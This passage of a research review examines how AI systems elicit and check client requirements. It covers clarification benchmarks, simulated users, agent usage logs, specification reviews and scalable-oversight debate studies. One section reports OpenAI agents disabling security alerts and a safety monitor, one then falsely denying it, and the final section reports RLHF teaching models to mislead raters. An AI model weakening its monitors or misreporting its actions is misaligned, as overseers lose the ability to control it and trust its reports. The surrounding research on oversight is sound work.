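The best evidence comes from *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models released over 16 months. Its 341 tasks involve building games, small applications and websites. The opening request averages about ten words, while the full document behind it averages 193 separate requirements. Each model questioned a simulated user for up to 20 rounds and then wrote its own requirements document. That document gained a point for each original requirement it covered and lost a point for each one it contradicted. Its score is the average over all the original requirements, ranging from −1 to 1.

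| Model | Released | Questions that revealed a requirement | Document score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 32% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 33% | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 27% | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 28% | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 20% | 0.73 |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 27% | 0.52 |

The newer models generally wrote better documents, though a smaller share of their questions revealed anything. Better guessing is part of the explanation, since GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote the best documents when it couldn't ask any questions.

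But GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that guessed best, also gained a lot from questioning the user. Across the six models, questioning raised the average score from 0.21 to 0.49. GLM-5.3 had the smallest proportional gain, 84%, rising by 0.24 from about 0.28. Qwen3 had the largest, 241%, but gained only 0.20 because it started at about 0.08. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose by at least 84% to 0.73, so it started no higher than 0.40 and gained at least 0.33, more than GLM-5.3 or Qwen3.

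It isn't clear whether GPT-5.6 Sol learned more from the user or made better use of what it heard. Chen and colleagues report how much each question revealed but not how much each model learned in total, and a model that asks many questions can learn a lot even if each one reveals little. GPT-5.6 Sol also played the simulated user in every conversation, and a model may find it easier to question a copy of itself.

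How well a model can do by guessing depends on what the researchers hid. In this test, a language model had reconstructed the requirements from existing benchmark tasks, and much of what a game or booking site needs is standard. The hidden facts in the planning problems were specific to one organisation on one day. On those problems, even a model that planned almost perfectly with full information did badly when it had to ask for the missing facts.

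Stronger models therefore seem much better at guessing what a typical client would want, and they learn somewhat more from the client in front of them. They are still poor at working out which of that client's circumstances to ask about. This broadly supports the earlier prediction that more domain knowledge would only modestly increase what an AI learns about a particular client. But newer models differ from older ones in much more than domain knowledge, so this isn't a clean test. Jin, Tang and Chen and their colleagues also didn't compare an older and a newer version of the same company's model. General ability did not predict success in the website interviews, where GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 found less than DeepSeek V3.2.

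Guessing well and building fast didn't make questions unnecessary. Chen and colleagues had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, build software from three kinds of instruction, with these scores:

| Type of software | Original request | Document written without asking | Document written after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Small applications | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Websites | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

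Simply writing out its assumptions before coding helped the AI. For applications and websites, asking the user added far more than that.

### Getting an AI to ask, and to stop

An AI can be told to ask more questions, but the answers don't always help it. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) studied users whose requests rest on false beliefs about the system. For example, a user tells a banking chatbot to pay her rent, assuming it will use her credit card at the end of the month. The chatbot pays at once from her current account, which leaves her overdrawn.

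They created 500 planning problems of this kind. The model saw the true situation, the user's mistaken picture of it, and the plan she expected the system to follow. It had to name all her goals, including those she hadn't stated. The researchers tried four fairly small open models: Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. None of them asked a question unprompted, though the instructions did tell them to name the goals directly. Three of the models then took a second version of the test, in which they first wrote questions and another model answered as the user. The results differed by model and type of problem:

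| Model and type of problem | All goals right without asking | All goals right after asking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, stacking blocks | 13% | 42% |
| Qwen, stacking blocks | 19% | 27% |
| Qwen, planning for rovers | 52% | 37% |

After asking questions, the models also more often listed goals the user didn't have. The share of answers with at least one such goal rose from 17% to 33% for Gemma and from 11% to 36% for Qwen, partly because the simulated user occasionally gave false information. At other times the simulated user listed its goals outright, which left the models nothing to infer.

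Changing how an AI decides what to ask may work better than telling it to ask more. *Turning Intent into Specifications*, by Wang, Han and colleagues, presents SpecBench, a benchmark with 50 software projects and 48 simulated users. Each AI read a summary of a user's past conversations with a coding assistant and could ask the user up to five or ten questions. It then predicted the user's answers to 80 multiple-choice questions about the design, such as how people should recover deleted files. Questions on which the user had no strong preference didn't count.

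| System | Underlying model | Cases where ten questions beat none | Runs that stopped asking early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buddy | Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% | 0% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 1% |
| Cursor CLI | GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 3% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 17% |

Gemini CLI sometimes stopped early even though its instructions were to continue unless it was confident about all 80 answers. When Claude Code and Cursor CLI wrote a full specification, they instead tended to use up their questions, although the later ones added little.

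Buddy, the researchers' own system, lists the decisions the project requires and creates three imitations of the user, each with a different amount of information about her. If all three confidently make the same choice, Buddy adopts it, and it asks the user only about the remaining decisions. Its specifications scored 4.28 out of 5, barely above Claude Code's 4.24, but it asked fewer questions. Since both systems ran on the same model, the difference came from how they used it. This agrees with the interview experiments, in which a prepared set of questions helped people who knew no more than before.

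Buddy's method is risky with real people because its three imitations of the user come from one model and could share a stereotype. If a clinic owner types short messages, all three might predict that she wants a simple system, and Buddy would then never ask her whether she does. The benchmark may miss this mistake because the user whose answers Buddy predicts is also a language model.

Unnecessary questions burden users. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of seven AI agents on 130 underspecified phone tasks, found that encouraging the agents to ask questions led them to ask more, including needless ones. The agents had most trouble recognising what they could learn only from the user. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, when users gave vague answers, GPT-5.6 Sol kept asking questions for 14 or 15 rounds, although only 8% of those questions revealed a requirement. When users gave precise answers,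 it stopped after two or three rounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped after two or three rounds with everyone. In the assistance-game calculation, a question that the client can't answer is a net loss.

Training can also teach an AI the wrong habit. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes an agent that practised on a cooperative simulated user. The user revealed the next item whenever the agent asked a general question, such as whether there was anything to add, so the agent soon learned to repeat such questions. The researchers then switched to a stricter user for training. This shows how much the simulated user's behaviour determines what counts as a good question.

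### What simulated users leave out

Researchers check their simulated users. Jin and colleagues replayed 33 interviews between people and compared what their simulated user revealed at each turn with what the human client had revealed. Agreement was fairly good, at 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the interviews, about a hair salon and a chain of ski resorts, seem to come from role-playing exercises, so the human clients were probably acting too. In *iPrefBench*, 96.6% of the simulated user's replies stuck to the information it had been given and answered only what the agent had asked. Some other simulated users are less reliable. *MultiVerse* (2026) cites earlier work that found errors in 40 to 47% of conversations with a simulated user from the benchmark τ-bench.

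A simulated user can pass these checks and still be a poor model of a client, because its needs are usually fixed before the conversation starts. The physician who wanted software for skin diseases changed his main objective when the analyst questioned him, and a user with a fixed list of needs can't do that. Chen and colleagues include simulated users who change their minds, based on patterns in real conversations between developers and coding agents. But they don't describe an updated list for these users, and they score the result against the original document, so a model could lose points for accurately recording a change.

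These tests also treat the list of requirements as complete. In *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), the prompt tells the simulated user that it knows the complete requirement. If the AI asks about something that isn't in the requirement, the user replies, "Make a reasonable assumption based on best practices." The user in the website interviews politely says it doesn't care, much as the clients in the Madrid experiments dismissed questions about security. If an AI asked the clinic owner who would read a patient's midnight reply about chest pain, that might be the most valuable question in the interview. But the AI would get no credit for it unless someone had already put it on the list. Wang and colleagues partly avoid this problem by giving credit for useful ideas the user hadn't thought of, although language models decide which ideas are useful.

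Finally, a simulated user can put every need into words, unlike the receptionist who knows which patients need a phone call but can't give the rule. Being able to watch users work wouldn't help an AI in these tests, because it can learn everything it needs by asking the right questions.

Some of these omissions raise the scores and others lower them. A simulated user never tires or forgets and can always explain what it wants, which makes the AI's job too easy. But it may also refuse to answer a reasonable general question. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) describes a simulated user that, when asked "any requirements for your meal?", reveals only the one item that matches precisely, even if others are close. A score of 32% therefore doesn't mean that the AI would find 32% of a real client's unstated needs.

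Tang and colleagues measured some of the difference between simulated and real users by having 19 people play the user in 79 sessions. The participants had notes containing the hidden facts and followed the same rule about specific questions as the simulated user. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or hinted at the problem without giving the fact that would fix it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user. However, people weren't harder to work with in every respect. On the same 22 problems, the AI's first plan was unworkable in 33% of sessions with people and 49% of those with the simulated user. The researchers then made their simulated user behave more like the participants and used that version for their main results. Like the simulated user, though, the participants were given the facts, so none had to discover what they wanted.

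### A trial with mock clients

Paludan, Fredsgård and colleagues (2025), in *If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours*, used participants who were closer to real clients. After interviewing designers from ten companies, they built an online tool to prepare clients for a first meeting about their organisation's visual identity. The fifty people who tried it had to supply their own answers, though they only imagined that they represented their workplace, an association or a made-up project.

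Each person used one of four versions, which all covered the same 17 questions. The questions came from either a fixed form or a chatbot running gpt-4o-mini, a much older model than those in the other tests. People either had to type their answers or could also choose from options, which the chatbot tailored to their earlier replies. When people typed their answers, the chatbot asked a follow-up question only if an answer was shorter than 60 characters.

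People rated the chatbot versions as less efficient and less dependable than the forms, by about 0.6 points on each measure. Some found the chatbot slow and repetitive, and several missed being able to go back and change an answer. People felt equally well prepared for the meeting whichever version they used.

The chatbot mainly made answers clearer, especially when it offered options. On a scale from 0 to 2, answers given with the chatbot's options scored 0.5 points higher for clarity than answers given with the form's fixed options. But clarity here meant readable, complete sentences, and the chatbot had written many of those sentences itself. The researchers report no significant effect on how specific or relevant the answers were. The trial therefore gives little reason to think this chatbot brought out needs the form had missed, though a newer model with more freedom to follow up might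 do better.

At the end, the tool showed people an AI-written interpretation of their answers. Many liked seeing their thoughts in different words, and one said this made it easier to be critical of them. Another said the AI had made things up. When the researchers went back to seven of the companies, designers worried that clients would accept such interpretations uncritically. One designer said they would trust an interpretation once the client had approved it, though the office workers had also approved the plan for their awkward tabletop.

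## Studies of people giving long tasks to AI

In most tests of how well AI asks clarifying questions, researchers write the vague requests themselves. People who delegate real work may write quite different requests, especially if the AI will work for hours before anyone sees a result.

In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 engineers, researchers and designers at their own institution to write instructions for a project lasting several months. All of them had used AI tools extensively. Each chose a project, such as planning a home renovation, and imagined handing it to a new team member. They spent 20 minutes writing for a human colleague and 20 minutes for an AI, in an order that varied from person to person.

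Instructions for the AI averaged 346 words, about twice the 175-word average for colleagues. Colleagues mostly got aims, reasons and open questions, while the AI also got steps, templates and lists of sources. Seven people added rules about when the AI must stop and report. One designer demanded a daily update from the AI, then gave it explicit permission to explore freely. Nobody thought a colleague needed that permission.

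In Zave and Jackson's terms, the participants gave their colleagues mainly a requirement and gave the AI much more of a specification. They expected a colleague to work out what they needed, but thought an AI would follow the instructions literally. One engineer worried that an AI told to "use a database" would choose a sophisticated one that was very hard to maintain.

A client who knows less than the AI takes a risk by writing the specification. The man planning a renovation listed the San Francisco offices the AI should consult, though he said he would only hire a person who already knew to go to the planning department. If his list omits an office, an AI that sticks to the list could miss a rule it would otherwise have found.

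The participants wanted an AI that would question them, challenge bad assumptions and let them steer as results came in. One said that people often lack a clear picture of what they want at the start. But they expected current AI to start immediately and "steamroll right ahead", so they tried to control everything in the first instruction. One compared this to steering a Mars rover with an 18-minute delay.

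Petridis and colleagues propose that AI should show rough drafts, try a miniature version of the whole job, and agree with the user on when to check in. They haven't built or tested any of this. Nobody gave the instructions to an AI, so the study shows what people expected of AI, not whether the longer instructions worked better. The participants were imagining models such as GPT-5, and newer models have since replaced those.

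### Agreeing on a specification first

Some software developers now use spec-driven development with coding agents, which are AI systems that write, edit and run software. As *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) describes it, the developer prepares a specification, a plan and a list of tasks before the agent writes any code. The specification is then the main place where the developer decides what to build. This revives the old case for early specification, with the new reason that agents tend to fill gaps in a specification with their own assumptions.

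In practice, the agent often writes the specification too. With GitHub's Spec Kit, a popular tool for this method, the agent drafts the specification from a short description and the developer reviews it. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a study of student projects, found 27 prompts that asked the agent for a specification. Their median length was 120 words, and one was just "you can write the spec". In six projects, an agent committed every specification.

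Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) report in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* that most of the evidence for the method comes from companies that sell tools for it. They interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of them tool makers, and studied Reddit discussions and 266 software repositories. Technical detail in a specification may help the agent, but it also makes the specification go out of date sooner. The practitioners mainly described comparing the specification with the code when they finished a change, not afterwards.

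The study that comes closest to measuring an effect is *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), in which 24 people each did two open-ended spreadsheet tasks with an AI, such as making a household budget or choosing a holiday from a large table of destinations. For one task, the AI started work immediately. For the other, it first asked questions and proposed a plan of up to seven steps, which the person could change before the AI started work on the spreadsheet.

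| Average per task | Plan first | Start at once |
|---|---|---|
| New requirements stated | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Further details about earlier requirements | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Requirements changed | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Share of new requirements stated only after the AI had edited the spreadsheet | 10% | 35% |
| Minutes spent | 10.4 | 8.8 |

People stated about the same number of requirements with or without a plan, but with a plan they stated more of them early and in more detail. This fits the earlier prediction, drawn from interviews with human clients, that specific questions would mostly add detail about subjects people had already raised. The questions prompted 37% of the new requirements, while reading the plan prompted 7%, and 14 of the 24 people accepted the first plan unchanged. People saw the plan after answering the questions, so they had fewer requirements left to add. Even so, they stated some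 requirements only when they saw the spreadsheet itself, after approving a plan for it.

The finished spreadsheets were similar with or without a plan, although people preferred working with one. Without a plan, they could ask for corrections, which took a minute or two. Corrections wouldn't help an owner whose AI had already texted 4,000 patients.

The study provides little evidence about long tasks, since people spent only about ten minutes on each one. Its other limitations are that the researchers work for Microsoft, which has since released the planning feature, and that only the planning version came with a demonstration of its controls.

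### People who can't read the code

The clinic owner could run a booking system that an AI built for her, but she couldn't read its code. Many people, including professionals, now make software this way, by describing what they want, trying the result and asking for changes. This is called vibe coding. Participants in *Good Vibrations?* (2025) described refining their intentions through conversation while reading little or no code.

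Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 vibe coders, split equally among professional developers, novices and people with no programming background. All three groups had similar opinions of the quality and weaknesses of AI-written code, but they differed in how often they checked it. About 45% of the professionals said they always checked the code before using it. The only participants who reported never checking it were non-developers. People with less experience also relied more on asking the AI to fix problems and had more trouble understanding the code when something went wrong.

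The survey relies on people's own accounts of their habits and doesn't show how many defects got through. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of blogs and other informal sources, reports similar habits: skipping tests, treating software as correct if it runs, and relying on the AI to find its own mistakes.

Running the software does reveal some problems. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a non-programmer who wrote a specification in Romanian for an application to manage school trips, had an AI build it, then tested it and got the bugs fixed. She knew how the trips worked, so she could recognise a wrong result. But she had completed a course on using AI, and one success doesn't show how often others fail.

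Trying an application is a much poorer test of needs that have no visible effect, such as security. The best evidence comes from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 work sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their conversations with coding agents. An automated scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote practically all the code, compared with 0.12 for code written by people. The projects may have differed in other ways, and the gap can't be put down to clients who couldn't read the code, because these users were mostly developers. But a client who can't read code has even less chance of noticing that she needed to ask for something safer.

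Knowing the subject seems to matter more than knowing how to program. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. A language model rated each user's expertise in the task and judged whether the session succeeded. It counted a success as verified only with firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation.

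| Users | Sessions with verified success |
|---|---|
| People in software-related jobs | 30% |
| People in other jobs | 26% |
| Novices in the task | 15% |
| People with intermediate or greater expertise in the task | 28–33% |

An accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert here, even if she has never programmed. Novices abandoned 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else.

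This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to direct an AI in a field they don't know, but the model rated expertise partly by how precisely people gave directions and whether they corrected the agent, so the rating may reflect how well the session went. Success also meant that users achieved what they set out to do, so if an owner asked for text reminders and got them, the session would count as a success even if the texts revealed a diagnosis.

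### How often agents ask and users interrupt

Two studies of logs from real use differ on whether agents ask for clarification more often than users interrupt them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found the reverse among the open-source developers they studied. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, a turn being one instruction and the work that follows it. Users interrupted it in 3.5 to 5.2% of turns and objected to the result after about another 46%.

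The two groups of users differ, and the researchers may have counted questions differently. Anthropic's list of reasons for stopping includes some that have little to do with a vague goal:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
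| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Neither set of logs shows whether the agent asked about the right things. In the planning tests, models learned decoy facts nearly as often as useful ones, so asking questions more often wouldn't necessarily be better.

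Experienced users gave the agent more freedom but also interrupted it more. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary. Watching seems sensible for someone who can recognise trouble, but an owner who doesn't know how appointment systems work might give the agent the same freedom without knowing when to stop it.

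Those figures, published in February 2026, describe a product that asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would replace user approval by default on most plans, allowing safe actions and blocking risky ones. Such a check could catch a dangerous command but is less likely to catch a harmless action the client didn't want, such as sending reminders two days ahead instead of one.

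### How often people change the goal

Research on human projects predicts that people will change some of their goals after seeing results, however well the AI questioned them. In the logs, people often object but seldom take up a new goal. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to classify sessions by the user's behaviour. It classed users as "mind changers", who redirect the goal partway through, in 4.6% of sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of the others. More often, users kept their goal and corrected the details. In the spreadsheet study, people also changed less than one requirement per task.

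The prediction therefore needs revising. People do ask for new things when they see results, but most of these requests add to the original goal or correct the agent's version of it. In the spreadsheet study, better questions also reduced late new requirements from about 2.2 per task to about 0.7. Some late requirements remained, as predicted, but fewer than the evidence from human projects suggested.

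It is still unknown whether the same is true of long tasks. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes. Someone who sees results every minute can adjust her goal in small steps that look like corrections in a log. If she gave a single instruction and came back a week later, the same adjustments might add up to a different project. Logs of closely supervised work can't show this larger change. Anthropic's study of expertise also excluded runs without a person in the conversation, where such changes would matter most.

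A better test would compare regular check-ins with a single instruction on a task lasting several days. The spreadsheet study comes closest, and its participants were about equally satisfied with the result whether or not they had agreed on a plan first.

### An instruction taken as permission

When an agent does something its user didn't want, the instruction may have been incomplete or the agent may have ignored it. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes. They used a language model to search 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which developers objected to an agent's work. Some of the sessions came from an earlier version of SWE-chat, so the two studies overlap.

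The agent had failed to follow a clear instruction in 36% of the episodes. An underspecified instruction was a cause in only 15%. For example, one developer who wanted separate numbered pages asked for pagination and got a page that scrolled endlessly. In 27% of the episodes, the cause wasn't clear from the conversation.

These figures suggest that many of the failures people notice would still happen with better elicitation. They are rough, because the model's judgement of the cause matched human experts' only 72% of the time. They also leave out every need the developer never noticed, since nobody objects to a missing feature they haven't thought of. The 15% is therefore a poor guide to how often instructions are incomplete.

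Two incidents at OpenAI are harder to classify. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that an agent making a repair in October turned off automatic alerts to the company's security team. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched a chat history, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. Another agent, asked to move a program, removed the program's safety monitor to make the program match an example. It then falsely told the user that it hadn't removed the monitor.

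The instructions didn't say to leave the safety monitor on, and hardly anyone asking for a program to be moved would think to add that. A clinic owner could make the same omission. She might tell an AI not to message anyone while it tidies her contact list, and the AI might then switch off the alert a nurse gets when a patient reports chest pain. If someone had asked her beforehand what the AI must not touch, she probably wouldn't have listed that alert.

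But the gap in the instruction doesn't excuse the agents. Keeping a safety monitor running is what contract lawyers would call an implied term, like walking around the vase. According to OpenAI, both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then read routine instructions as permission to weaken them. They could have asked instead, which would have taken the user a few seconds. In an assistance game, asking is the better choice when a wrong guess could do this much harm, even if the agent is fairly sure. The false denial is a separate fault that no gap in the instruction could justify.

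OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for why its agents disabled their safety monitors, but that it might be "benign" over-persistence. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company hadn't ruled out a tendency to evade monitoring. If such a tendency was the cause, clearer instructions would do little good, because elicitation research assumes a specialist who is trying to serve the client.

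The company had also seen several other agents launch software with monitoring off, but the news reports don't include how many agents left it on. Incidents like these can show that a failure is possible, and sometimes how it happened, but not how common it is.

They do expose a weakness in the predictions about unstated needs, which were mostly about whether an AI would think of a need the client hadn't mentioned. These agents thought of the need but settled the question themselves. An AI that knows more about clinics would presumably recognise more such needs, but that helps the owner only if the AI acts on them or raises them with her.

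She can protect the most important safeguards without relying on the AI's judgement or her own wording. If the chest-pain alert runs on a system the AI has no permission to change, it will keep working even if she forgets to mention it.

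## Experiments on non-experts checking expert work

An alert on a system that the AI can't change stays on whether or not anyone reads the AI's work. For everything else, the client has to judge the work. Software clients have always had to judge what they receive as well as say what they want, and projects help them judge it in three main ways.

In a review, people search a specification or draft for faults before anyone builds on it. In an acceptance test, the client runs the product through agreed cases and accepts it only if it passes. In trial use, people do their real work with it for a while. The clinic owner could read the AI's plan for her reminders, then book an appointment for an imaginary patient and see whether the right text reaches her own phone, then send reminders to one doctor's patients for two weeks. The later checks are closer to real life, but failures in them do more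 harm. A trial can show that patients find the texts rude, which a review can't, but only after some patients have received them.

### How many faults reviewers find

Careful readers miss many of the faults in a specification. In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta had 18 developers at Lucent Technologies look for faults in two specifications, repeating an experiment they had run with 48 graduate students. One document described a water-level monitor for a steam plant and the other a car's cruise control. The researchers had found 42 faults in the first document and 26 in the second, none of them planted, and they scored each team of three by how many of those it reported. Each person read alone for up to two hours, then met with their two teammates to combine their findings.

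Some readers got only a list of the types of specification fault. Others got a checklist of questions, such as what happens if input arrives faster than the system can process it. The rest used "scenarios", step-by-step procedures for finding one class of fault. Each member of a scenario team looked for a different class: inconsistent data, incorrect functions, or missing and ambiguous functions.

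| Average share of known faults found | No method | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals, water monitor | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |
| Students, water monitor | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |

Professional teams found 21% of the known faults without scenarios and 38% with them. Checklists, which Porter and Votta call the industry standard, were no better than having no method. The scenarios covered only about half of the faults on the checklist, yet teams using them found more. Giving each reader one narrow job seems to have worked better than asking every reader to look for all types of fault.

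The team meetings produced no net gain in faults found. Professionals found 5% of the faults for the first time in a meeting, but the teams failed to report about 7% that one reader had already noticed. Porter and Votta suggest that the readers forgot these faults or were talked out of them.

Each professional figure in the table comes from only two teams, so the exact numbers mean little. The students may have done better because the documents used a formal notation and they were taking a course in formal methods. *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* (Lanubile and Visaggio, 1997) describes difficulties in repeating the experiment among people with a different culture and skills, so the gain from scenarios may not carry over everywhere.

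The professionals missed more than 60% of the known faults even with the best method. None of the readers was a client, so they could notice that two pages contradicted each other but had no way to learn whether the plant's operators wanted a different system.

### Fit for purpose and technically sound

A client who checks a result makes two judgements. She judges whether it serves her purpose, which she can often do well, and whether it is technically sound, which she often can't. Most of the questions about the clinic's reminders fall mainly under one or the other:

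| Question | Kind of judgement | Can the owner answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Will this wording suit my patients? | Purpose | Yes, by reading a sample |
| Is the message discreet enough, given what discretion costs in attendance? | Purpose | Yes, if someone tells her correctly what each version reveals and costs |
| Does a patient who moves an appointment still get the old reminder? | Soundness | Yes, if she thinks of trying it |
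| Do reminders go out at the right hour after the clocks change? | Soundness | Not before the day, unless someone simulates it |
| Could an outsider read the phone numbers? | Soundness | No |

The question about discretion shows that the two judgements depend on each other. Only the owner can decide how much attendance to give up for privacy, but she decides using facts the AI supplies. If the AI is wrong about what a locked phone displays, she will approve a message she would have rejected had she known. So she can keep all the authority over the purpose and still not get what she wants.

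*Intent Formalization* (2026), a paper on AI-written code, points out that only the user can say whether a specification is right. A precise specification doesn't help if the user can't understand it. In the *STL* (2023) experiment, 62 people read rules written in a formal logic and judged whether the rules would keep a simulated agent safe and let it finish a game of capture the flag. People tended to say yes, which made them more accurate on valid rules and less accurate on invalid ones. They were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong, and those who already knew formal methods were especially overconfident.

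In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), beginning programmers struggled to understand AI-written code when they had to predict its output.

Concrete examples work better. A tool called TiCoder has an AI write small tests, each giving an input and the expected result, and the user approves or rejects them. *Intent Formalization* reports that 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often with this help. The method should suit the owner even better than it suits developers, because an example can be written without code. An AI could tell her, "A patient books on Sunday evening for Monday at nine, and no reminder goes out," and ask whether that is right. Part of the question of whether the code is sound then becomes a question about what she wants it to do. But she sees only the cases the AI chose, and she could judge all of them correctly while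 an important case is missing.

### Judges who know less than the system

Research on *scalable oversight* is about how people can supervise AI that knows more than they do, which is the general form of the owner's problem. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used a design called sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed. The experimenter picks a task on which the model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experimenter uses experts or an answer key only at the end, to score those answers.

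Bowman and colleagues tested people on difficult exam questions and on questions about stories too long to read in the five minutes allowed. People working with a chatbot beat both the chatbot and their own unaided scores. On the exam questions, people alone got 57% right, the chatbot at its best got 66%, and people with the chatbot got 75%. Experts would have scored about 90%. Participants learned to ask for definitions and facts before asking for an answer, to ask separately whether each option was true or false, and to restart the conversation when they suspected that the chatbot had made something up.

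Their confidence rose more than their accuracy. On the exam questions, their confidence rose from 54% without the model to 80% with it. When the group's combined answer carried the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time. Participants sometimes accepted confident false claims because they knew too little to check them. The conditions were also easier than the owner's, because participants saw the correct answer after every question and could learn which of their tactics worked. Only four people's results counted for each task, because the researchers excluded one person from each group who had done too well alone.

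That chatbot was trying to help, but in other experiments some advisers argue for a wrong answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that only the AIs could see. Some judges questioned a single AI, which the researchers had assigned to defend the right answer half of the time and the wrong one otherwise. Others read a debate between two AIs defending opposite answers. In both setups, the AIs could quote the story, and software marked each quotation as genuine or not.

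People answered 60% of the questions correctly with no help, 78% with the single adviser and 88% with the debate. Khan and colleagues then made the AIs more persuasive and had a language model judge them. A more persuasive single adviser made the judge less accurate, but more persuasive debaters made it more accurate. The debater with the right answer gained more from the added persuasiveness, since it could quote from a true account and point out its opponent's errors. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reviews this work, notes that a single adviser can also cause automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine.

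The most recent test with people is less encouraging. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people and used questions on ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants started with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one. They gave an answer, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again. The table sets their results beside the earlier ones:

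| Experiment | Before or without help | With one AI | With two AIs debating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, exam questions | 57% | 75% | |
| Bowman and colleagues, long stories | 49% | 77% | |
| Khan and colleagues, unseen stories | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues, single-adviser group | 51% | 49% | |
| Carro and colleagues, debate group | 41% | | 58% |

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate corrects people's judgement and a single adviser doesn't. The gain from debate was statistically significant (p = .028), but the group began below the 50% expected by chance. Changing answers at random would have raised its score towards 50%, which could explain perhaps half of the 16-point gain. Another group read a debate and then answered a related question, scoring 58%, which was not significantly better than chance. The debates probably helped, but people who had read one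 were still wrong about 40% of the time.

Khan's judges may have done so much better because they had quotations that software had checked. The judges in the newer experiment had only competing assertions, in turns of at most 100 words. Carro and colleagues also cite earlier work in which debate didn't consistently beat a judge answering alone unless the debaters had information the judge lacked. Results also depend on the questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging claims about COVID-19 reached 70% accuracy with debate.

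Combining people's separate judgements helped more than letting them talk. When Carro and colleagues grouped participants and weighted each person's vote by their confidence, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. When people who had already read a debate talked with each other, their accuracy stayed at about 62%. The inspection teams' meetings were just as unproductive, which suggests that an owner who consults two colleagues should get their opinions separately before they meet.

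The owner could instead use a second AI as the judge. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but lowered that of Gemma 3, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance, but it was still far more accurate than the people were because it already had much of the relevant knowledge. A second model may well be a better judge of published facts than the owner, but it can't replace her on facts about her own patients, such as whether half of them share a phone.

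### Answers that training has made convincing

Many companies train models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. If the raters can't tell right from wrong, RLHF could reward a model for seeming right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that this happened in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs, and had people judge the results before and after training. Raters had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

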